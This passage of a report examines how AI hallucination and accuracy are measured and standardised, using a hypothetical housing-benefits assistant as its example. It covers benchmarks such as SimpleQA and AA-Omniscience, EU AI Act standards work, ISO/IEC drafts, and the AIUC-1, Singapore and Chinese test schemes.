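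OpenAI published a real example with the paper. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

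A single score still hides how often a model is right, wrong or abstains. A program that never answers gets 0, which beats both of these models. The agency should therefore ask for all three shares and choose its own penalty for wrong answers. Abstention also works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Princeton University researchers found that most of the agents they tested could not distinguish tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. They also found that errors in one benchmark's answer key made some agents look overconfident when they had been right. The agency should therefore recheck its accepted decisions before it blames the assistant.

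#### Rates for particular models

*AA-Omniscience*, a public benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, scores abstentions differently from errors. The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced it in November 2025. Its index runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer and giving nothing for an abstention.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, answered about 53 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any earlier model, and had an index of 13. Its published hallucination rate was 88 per cent. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, so it shows how often the model answered wrongly when it could have abstained. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 41 per cent of all the questions wrongly. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of a little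 over a quarter, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

These results are a year old and don't apply to the models on sale in late 2026. They are mainly useful for learning how to read a hallucination rate. By this definition, assistant A in the example above would have a rate of 100 per cent and B 13 per cent, although A is right on 90 per cent of claims. An agency comparing suppliers should check the denominator and the exact model version before it looks at the rate.

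The questions in *AA-Omniscience* also test what a model knows without documents. The housing assistant works from the case file and the regulations, and may misread them at a quite different rate. A low rate on the public benchmark is a reason to shortlist a model, but the 300 closed claims remain the better test.

### Reporting the result

The last two practices in NIST's draft cover sharing the details of an evaluation (3.2) and making qualified claims (3.3). "The assistant is 98 per cent accurate" is an unqualified claim. A better version might read: "In September 2026, version 1.4 of the assistant produced one draft for each of 300 closed English-language claims, chosen at random from all offices. Two senior caseworkers confirmed errors in six of the drafts (2 per cent, 95 per cent interval 0.9 to 4.3)." A reader can tell from this version that the result does not cover Urdu files or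 the January rules.

Current practice falls far short of this guidance. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a collection of about 230,000 results for nearly 5,800 models. Model providers disclosed settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time, and named the platform that served the model only 2 per cent of the time. Without those details, a buyer who gets a worse result can't tell whether the model, the settings or the platform caused it.

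The network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down the experiments they plan to run, and even draft the report, before they start evaluating the model. For the housing agency, this would fit well with the EU AI Act's requirement to define thresholds in advance, and it would prevent the agency from dropping an unflattering metric after seeing the results.

NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers consider it essential for checking safety and compliance. When they had a language model check complete transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. The housing agency can't publish its case files, but it could let an auditor read them on its premises and publish the instructions, settings and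 results for each numbered claim. According to AISI, Canada's institute likewise argues that evaluators should be as open as possible while withholding sensitive material.

The Princeton researchers also want reports to state whether a person will check the output. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to help a caseworker but far too unreliable to decide claims alone. This is a sensible addition, provided someone has measured how well caseworkers check the system's output.

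### Assessing the whole system

An automated benchmark can't measure that, because it doesn't involve caseworkers. NIST's other new draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), could help. NIST published it in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "Athlon" comes from sports such as the decathlon. The draft describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

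The vocabulary takes time to learn, but the flexibility suits the housing agency. Its events might include the run of 300 closed claims and a trial in which caseworkers process files with the assistant's help. Its tools might include an LLM judge and a questionnaire for the caseworkers. As in the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST leaves the metrics and pass marks to the organisation, so an agency without evaluation staff may find it easier to start with a concrete benchmark.

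Methods for testing whole systems are less settled than those for testing models. AISI reports that the network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems but have not yet agreed on how. Singapore's institute has since recommended realistic test environments and a combination of fixed rules, LLM judges and human evaluation.

A trial with caseworkers is worthwhile because the agency's existing figures rest on only 15 wrong drafts. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 12 of the 15 wrongful refusals, which reduced the rate from 6 to 1.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the share they catch is about 55 to 93 per cent, so even if the 6 per cent were exact, the rate after checking could be between 0.4 and 2.7 per cent. If the agency mixed 100 wrong drafts into a trial on closed claims and caseworkers caught 80 of them, the interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 per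 cent. Because the claims are closed, the trial would put no applicant at risk.

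## Accuracy standards in Europe and at ISO, 2023 to 2026

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and EU legislators left it to harmonised standards to explain how providers can measure and demonstrate this. No such standard on accuracy exists yet, so a provider of the housing assistant still has to decide for itself what counts as an error, how many claims to test and how to report the result.

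### Two missed deadlines

In June 2021, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission moved it to August. According to the European Parliament, they missed the new deadline too. The Commission's 2025 request replaced the first one and covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the final Act, which include the rules on accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment.

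By February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts against a checklist for harmonised standards and found problems. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively. The main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the drafts fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission described these results in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

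That is difficult to achieve in a standard that covers every sector. A requirement to "select suitable accuracy metrics" would fit any AI system, but it would let the provider of the housing assistant count only wrong conclusions and ignore unsupported findings. A requirement to count every draft containing a finding that the case file doesn't support would prevent this, but it would make no sense for software that sorts X-ray images. The committee could write separate rules for each type of task, though its members would then have more to agree on.

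### The 2025 acceleration measures

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

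Each draft would still go to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested. Normally the committee addresses the comments and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. Under the new measures, the national bodies skip the vote if the enquiry result is positive, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version of the standard.

This saves time, but a fault that someone points out during the enquiry can remain in the first version. For instance, a tenants' organisation might object that a draft on accuracy ignores unsupported findings. Even if the whole committee agreed, providers could follow the uncorrected text until the next version came out.

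### Separate projects for accuracy and robustness

A single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness, as the second part of a series on trustworthiness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, describes high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields or applications. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026.

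By July, the joint draft no longer appeared under that number. Portail Qualité listed logging as Part 1 of the series, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness then became separate projects, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. The German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the accuracy project in its record *AI trustworthiness framework*, and gives the same date for robustness.

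The new numbering could confuse buyers. A supplier that claims to follow "prEN 18229-2" might mean the old draft on accuracy and robustness or the current one on transparency. The housing agency should ask for the title and date of the draft as well as the number.

The catalogue entries give no reason for the split. One advantage is that the Commission could accept a standard on accuracy even if the one on robustness is late. But Article 15 of the Act also covers cybersecurity, which has its own draft, prEN 18282, so a provider will eventually have to consult three documents for one article.

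According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 is planned to contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for providers in any sector. A standard this general is unlikely to set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. It could still require every provider to define what counts as an error before testing, choose test cases at random and report a margin of uncertainty. Those rules would stop a provider from declaring only that the assistant "reaches the right conclusion in 95 per cent of cases".

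### The new dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744

The missing standards were one reason the EU changed the law. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to simplify digital rules (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the European Parliament, the legislators adopted it on 29 May 2026.

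Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits, were due to start the same day, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The accuracy standard may not be ready by December 2027 either. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard the Commission has accepted, was cited in the Official Journal eleven and a half months after its public enquiry began. At the same pace, an accuracy standard would have to go to enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be available when the duties begin. Skipping the formal vote could shorten the process, and the committee may be able to reuse text from the old joint draft, but accuracy is harder to agree on than management procedures.

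If the standard is late, the provider of the housing assistant still has to comply with Article 15, but without a presumption of conformity. The Commission could instead adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", under Article 41 of the Act. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt any, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

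Companies that develop general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers these companies to the Code of Practice, which doesn't provide a presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286: published in July, cited in October

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have under Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the AI Act. Its history illustrates the difference between publishing a standard and citing it:

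| Date | Event | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | CEN opens the public enquiry on the draft | No |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the text | No |
| July 2026 | The standards bodies publish it | No |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation in the Official Journal takes effect | Yes, for quality management |

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reported the standard's approval in June. A catalogue entry from that month still lists it as "Not Harmonized". Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 later cited the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the publication date, probably because it uses the date of that citation.

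From July to October, a provider could buy EN 18286 and organise its work around it, but doing so had no special legal effect. BSI, the British standards body, said in its 23 July announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), that the standard was "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was twelve weeks early. It was also too broad, because a quality management standard can't create a presumption that a system is accurate.

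CEN's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as having characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, and a note explains that the term pertains to compliance with the AI Act. The general quality standard, ISO 9001, also includes customers' expectations. For example, a housing agency might expect an assistant to save its caseworkers time, but EN 18286 does not cover this kind of quality.

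The draft has clauses on verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. An annex covers the choice of technical specifications and the relationship with other harmonised standards. For the assistant, the quality system should ensure that someone reruns the 400 test claims whenever the supplier changes the model. Article 15, and therefore the accuracy standard, covers whether a wrongful refusal rate of 6 per cent is acceptable, though the standard may not settle the question.

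EN 18286 is needed even though ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, already exists. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can include damage to the organisation's own plans. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A newspaper article about a failed software project would therefore be a risk to the housing agency under ISO/IEC 42001, while the Act is concerned with harms such as a family losing its rent support.

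A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to start again, since another annex to draft EN 18286 compares the two standards clause by clause. The provider can probably keep its audit procedures and training records. But the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has not been cited in the Official Journal under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### ISO/IEC 23282 and the evaluation of language systems

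The international draft most relevant to the housing assistant is ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems. It is at the Draft International Standard (DIS) stage, when national bodies vote and comment on a complete text. The Finnish comment period ran from 6 September to 4 November 2026, according to the standards association SFS (2026).

The scope covers how to select, implement and interpret evaluation methods, including requirements for calculating the metrics and for the technical resources used. A common method would be useful even without pass marks, because suppliers can currently get different scores for the same output if, for example, one removes word endings before comparing two texts and another doesn't.

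The German edition also has a European number, prEN ISO/IEC 23282, so the text may become a European standard, though not necessarily a harmonised one.

In the contents list, ISO/IEC includes several tasks that the housing assistant performs:

| What the assistant does | Closest heading in the draft |
|---|---|
| Finds the relevant regulations | Content-based document search |
| Decides whether an insurance payment counts as savings | Question answering |
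| Condenses the case file | Automatic summarisation |
| Writes the assessment | Constrained text generation |
| Combines all of these steps | Evaluation of multi-component systems |

Some of these sections are short. Automatic summarisation takes up about one page, question answering about two, and the requirements for test data less than one, compared with four for speaker recognition.

For generated text, ISO/IEC lists these metrics, among others:

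- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. It reduces the score if the output is too short.
- **ROUGE**, the family of measures from Section 5, also compares wording with a reference.
- **BERTScore** represents words as vectors and compares those, so different words with similar meanings can match.
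- **COMET** is a model trained on people's ratings of translations, which predicts how good they would find a new one.
- **Perplexity** measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

#### A false answer with a high score

All five can give a false sentence a good score. Suppose a senior caseworker has written this reference answer:

> The pending insurance payment does not count as savings under the current regulations.

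The assistant's answer leaves out one word:

> The pending insurance payment does count as savings under the current regulations.

The answer is false and could lead to a refusal, but all 12 of its words occur in the 13-word reference. ROUGE-1, which compares individual words, combines the matching shares of the answer (12/12) and the reference (12/13) into a score of 0.96 out of 1. BLEU also compares sequences of up to four words. The missing "not" prevents some of these from matching, but the score is still about 0.77.

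With the ROUGE cut-off of 0.3 from Section 5, which can mark correct answers as hallucinations, software would accept this false one.

BERTScore handles correct paraphrases better, but it may also rate the false answer highly because nearly every word in it has an exact match in a similar context. COMET could learn from its training data that a missing "not" is a serious error, but that data consists of translations, not benefit decisions.

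Perplexity doesn't use a reference at all. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. Suppose that in a sentence of 20 tokens, the model gives the old savings limit, €6,000, a probability of 0.6 and the new limit, €8,000, a probability of 0.2. If the figure is one token and everything else is equal, the correct sentence has a perplexity about 6 per cent higher than the outdated one. A provider that chose the version with the lower perplexity would choose the wrong limit.

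A sudden fall in BLEU after an update may still help the agency notice drafts that end halfway through, and ROUGE takes almost no computation. But these metrics are poor evidence that the drafts are true or faithful to the case file.

#### Human ratings and the missing heading

ISO/IEC also lists protocols for human evaluation, mainly from speech technology. In the diagnostic and modified rhyme tests, listeners try to tell similar-sounding words apart. MUSHRA compares the quality of audio recordings. The mean opinion score, an average of individual ratings, could also apply to text. But if five readers rate a fluent draft 4 or 5 out of 5 without opening the case file, the average won't show that the adult son is invented.

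No heading in the contents list mentions hallucination, factuality or faithfulness, but the full text may still cover them. The draft has a section on error criteria, and people who assess translations commonly count additions and omissions as errors. If ISO/IEC 23282 does the same, its criteria would cover both the invented son and the missing insurance payment. The section on question answering could also require testers to compare each answer with its source.

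Another section covers extracting claims and facts. This resembles the first step of claim-level checking, but finding the claim "the applicant lives with an adult son" doesn't establish whether it is true.

An agency that wants to require ISO/IEC 23282 in a contract should therefore read the full text first. If the standard does not cover hallucination, the contract can add a requirement, for example that two people check every finding in 300 drafts against the case file and the current regulations. The committee may also change the draft in response to this autumn's comments.

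### Other projects at ISO and IEC

Three other international projects could fill some of the gaps. ISO numbers the stages of its work, starting at 20.00 when it registers a new project. The draft then goes through committee (30), public enquiry (40) and final approval (50) before publication (60).

| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation methods for language systems | Draft International Standard; comment period ended November 2026 in Finland |
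| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative text systems | 20.00, with a working group's draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Output quality of generative AI | 20.00, February 2026; still in development in July |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks | Not stated in Luxembourg's July 2026 list, which names only the series |

TS 42119-8, which covers systems that respond to a text prompt with text, is probably the most relevant of the three. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, it will contain requirements as well as guidance, treat safety as part of quality, and build on ISO/IEC 23282. If the metrics in ISO/IEC 23282 don't detect false statements, the committee will have to add methods that do. Red teaming, which is in scope, can help find false statements. For instance, a tester could give the housing assistant a file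 with two contradictory bank statements and see whether it invents an explanation.

The provider would still need a random sample to declare an error rate, because red-team testers deliberately choose cases that are likely to fail.

ISO/IEC 25590 is guidance on measuring the quality of the data that generative AI produces. ISS's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* describes a scope that takes into account the context of an application and the people who make it, use it or are affected by it. For example, a caseworker may consider a draft good because it is short and well organised, while the applicant needs it to explain exactly why a claim failed. The guidance might help an agency measure both, but an auditor would have little to enforce because it is only guidance.

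The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 describes formal methods, which can prove mathematically that no input within a defined range changes the result. Such proofs are not practical for a large language model that reads a 60-page case file. Part 3 describes statistical methods, which are more promising because they need only a sample of altered inputs and a count of how often the result changes.

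The housing agency could run 300 claims unaltered and again with small alterations, such as a crooked scan or a different page order. If the conclusion changes for 9 claims, the rate of change is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. The assistant sometimes reaches a different conclusion even when the file is identical, so the agency should also run the unaltered files twice. If the conclusion changes in 2 per cent of those cases, the alterations account for only about one percentage point, too small a difference to establish with 300 claims.

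Even with these projects, the assistant's final decision still needs ordinary testing. That decision, "eligible" or "ineligible", is a classification, and Portail Qualité lists a separate draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classification systems. An evaluation of the assistant might eventually use ISO/IEC 4213 for the decision and TS 42119-8 for the text that explains it.

### Who can see the drafts

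The people who write these standards make decisions that affect applicants. If the experts on accuracy decided that providers need only count wrong conclusions, the 5 per cent of housing drafts with an unsupported finding would not appear in the declared results. A tenants' organisation would struggle to find out who had argued for this. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, coordinates a public newsletter about the work, but warns in it that all current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

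Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the standards work and that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission should ensure the public can follow their development. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to have consultants disclose their clients. Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

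The complaint relied partly on a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). But in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho noted that the judgment applied to finished and approved standards. The Court had not decided whether the public also has a right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

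#### The reasons for confidentiality

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. In their contribution to the Commission's reply, they cite an internal regulation under which working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. The Commission's reply gives three main reasons for confidentiality:

- Experts assign the rights to use their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the organisations' commercial interests.
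- A code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom that person works for, without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes.
- A draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, so in the Commission's view the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to it.

The commercial argument is reasonable for the text of a draft, because fewer people might buy a standard if they could read an almost identical version for free. It is much weaker for a list of participants and their employers, because the list is not a substitute for the standard. The code of conduct may help experts speak freely, but the committee could publish affiliations without attributing individual remarks.

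The Commission also points out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. This is a safeguard under the normal procedure, but a weaker one under the acceleration measures, because the committee may put off addressing the comments until the next version.

On industry's influence, the Commission cites a 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups in which more than half of the experts were independents or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, so outsiders can't examine them. "Independents" could include consultants who work for AI companies, and the category doesn't show who their clients are.

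Civil society has some influence. A small-business association leads the working group for EN 18286, and consumer representatives follow all the working groups. The EU helps fund this participation, with an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, although these grants cover all their standards work, not just AI.

The Commission refused to hold JTC 21 to the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a good reason to allow members with conflicts of interest, but not to exempt them from disclosing those conflicts.

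#### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the content of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

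The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission can't simply rewrite the internal rules of private organisations, but new legislation could go further. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the Council could use it to require the publication of minutes and affiliations, but the new law would probably take effect too late for the first standards on accuracy and robustness.

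## Certification and national test schemes, 2025 to 2026

A housing agency that wants outside evidence before the accuracy standards are finished can turn to a private certificate or a government's test method. Three schemes include a test of hallucination or output quality:

| Scheme | Who tests | How often | On what data | Pass mark | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, private certification | The certification company | At least every three months | Adversarial scenarios, with a scope based on a list of risks | None in the requirement itself | The certificate; buyers have to ask for test results |
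| Singapore's Starter Kit, government guidance | The developer, or a tester it hires | Before launch and after changes | Questions and documents chosen for the application | The organisation sets its own | Nothing required |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025, national standard | The provider or an outside evaluator | Again after important updates | At least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90 per cent, mostly for prohibited content | Limits of the service, but not test results |

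### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, according to the security executive Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One area, reliability, has only four requirements. The voice software company ElevenLabs summarises them as safeguards against hallucinated outputs, restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and third-party tests of both. A tool call is an instruction from the agent to other software, for instance to change a record in a benefits database.

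AIUC-1 requires companies to "appoint expert third parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months", as worded in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The evidence for meeting this requirement is a report of the results. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of the control, the company should also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, and base the tests' scope and methods on its risk taxonomy (its list of the harms the system could cause).

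The requirement has no pass mark. A report showing errors in 10 per cent of housing drafts would meet its wording as well as one showing errors in 1 per cent. AIUC may apply its own limit when deciding whether to certify, so a buyer should ask what limit, if any, it uses and how it defines an error.

Certification has three steps, according to the audit firm Schellman. AIUC first helps the client close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. It then tests the system in production against adversarial scenarios, looking for hallucinations, data leaks and other failures. Finally, an independent auditor such as Schellman assesses the evidence. BSI also offers this audit, which covers governance, policies and operational controls. According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor writes the final report and AIUC issues the certificate.

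Like red teaming, adversarial scenarios can expose weaknesses but can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary claims. An agency that needs that rate for a declaration under the EU AI Act still has to test a random sample of those claims.

A certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which sells customer service agents. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. Even those can be out of date. If the tester visits in December and the savings limit rises in January, the assistant may apply the old limit for two months before the next test in March. The agency should rerun its own test claims whenever the rules change.

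The buyer also needs to know what AIUC tested. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify, with which tools and data. Suppose the software company has its assistant certified with a tidy sample database of regulations. The certificate offers little assurance about how the assistant will perform with the agency's own database, which may still contain last year's rules.

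### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, launched its assurance programme STAR for AI in October 2025. The programme uses the AI Controls Matrix, whose June 2026 version has 247 control objectives in 18 security domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about how its AI service implements the controls. It can add an automated check of its answers, but there is no outside audit. Level 2 involves an independent assessment. When Level 2 started in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to qualify, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains. Companies can now build on an information security certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 instead.

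The Cloud Security Alliance's programme overview, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, mentions no hallucination test at either level. The housing agency could use a listing to check how a supplier protects case files, but not how often its assistant invents a household member. STAR has an advantage in openness because the alliance publishes listings in a public registry. The alliance has added AIUC-1 certifications to the same registry, so a buyer who finds a supplier there should check which of the two it holds.

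### Singapore's Starter Kit

The most detailed guidance on testing for hallucination is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is voluntary and covers finished applications, not just the models behind them. IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real systems. It lists hallucination and inaccuracy first among five risks and defines them as output that is wrong about universal facts or about specific source documents. This definition includes both the outdated savings limit and the invented son.

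If testers have a reference answer, they compare the output with it. For long answers, IMDA suggests splitting both texts into claims and calculating two scores:

precision = accurate claims in the output / all claims in the output

completeness = accurate claims in the output / claims in the reference answer

Suppose a senior caseworker's reference assessment contains ten claims. The assistant's draft contains nine, of which eight match the reference and the ninth is the invented son. Precision is 8/9, or 89 per cent, and completeness is 8/10, or 80 per cent. If one of the two missing claims is the pending insurance payment, only completeness reflects the omission. Both scores weight every claim equally, so leaving out the payment lowers completeness no more than leaving out the date of the application.

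Testers who have no reference answer can check whether the source supports each claim. To find omissions in a summary, software picks out important names and terms in the source, writes questions about them, and has a language model answer using only the summary. If the summary left out a payment involving an insurer, a question about the insurer would expose the omission. IMDA points out that a summary that copied the whole source would get perfect scores for both support and completeness, so testers may also want to measure the summary's length.

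#### Testing the search separately

IMDA recommends testing the parts of a retrieval system even when the final answers look right. The housing assistant could retrieve last year's regulations and still write the correct limit of €8,000 from its training data. To catch this, testers list the passages the search should find for each claim and count how many it finds. If a decision depends on four rules and the search returns three of them, its recall is 75 per cent.

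They should also test how the model responds when its knowledge base lacks the answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes one piece of information at a time from a knowledge base and checks whether the model still answers. When the tool removes the rule on pending payments, the housing assistant should abstain. If it still produces a confident finding, it is relying on something other than the regulations.

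One test from the pilot resembles the agency's situation. The assurance company Resaro tested a system that summarises suspected money laundering cases for investigators. The test used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults, such as missing values and contradictory figures. Resaro extracted the facts from each summary and compared amounts, dates and names with the correct ones. The agency could copy this design using bad scans and contradictory bank statements, but it would need a second measure for omissions because Resaro's main score was precision.

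Resaro also tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the method so that testers of similar systems can reuse it. The pilot has since become a permanent sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation expects the sandbox's testing partners to know the difference between testing a model and testing an application. Singapore's proposal for the international standard ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 builds on the same work, according to SmartCitiesWorld.

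#### Sample sizes and thresholds

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but 50 error-free answers would rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent, and 200 would rule out only rates above 1.5 per cent.

Detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63 per cent.

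IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical chatbot needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation chooses a threshold before testing. It might compare the system with human performance, similar products or the system's previous version. For severe harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", where a single test failure blocks the release.

Singapore's government agencies can use a ready-made test called Litmus, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95 per cent safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet the default threshold, but any of them that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation. A housing agency could likewise limit wrongful refusals to 2 per cent overall and allow no citations of regulations that don't exist.

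An organisation may also adjust its threshold after testing. IMDA says it shouldn't lower the threshold just to pass, but allows a lower one with proper justification, such as the addition of a later safeguard. The EU AI Act requires providers to test against thresholds they defined beforehand, so a European provider that relaxes its threshold after seeing the results should run a new test on claims it hasn't used before.

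### China's GB/T 45654-2025

China sets the most exact pass marks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is mainly for services that can influence public opinion, and supports their registration with the authorities. It defines generative AI services as ones offered to the public, so an assistant that only caseworkers use would probably fall outside it.

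The numerical tests of a service's output are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the same risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Most of the 31 risks are kinds of prohibited or harmful content, such as incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property, so the first two rows do not amount to a requirement for 90 per cent accuracy. Only two risks directly concern falsehood. One is "false and harmful information", and the other, which applies to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, is content that is grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge or mainstream perception.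 A further risk for these services is content that isn't grossly wrong but doesn't help the user. An outdated savings limit that is off by €2,000 probably wouldn't count under any of these three.

Falsehood also has little effect on the score. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 have to cover false and harmful information and only 20 have to cover gross inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank that just met these minimums would include about 35 on these two risks. A service could fail all 35, pass everything else and score 96.5 per cent.

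For accuracy in the ordinary sense, the provider must use technical measures to reduce errors. The assessor checks that the technical documentation includes these measures but does not test whether they work. A provider of a housing chatbot could presumably satisfy this part by pointing to its retrieval system, even if the system retrieved the wrong year's regulations.

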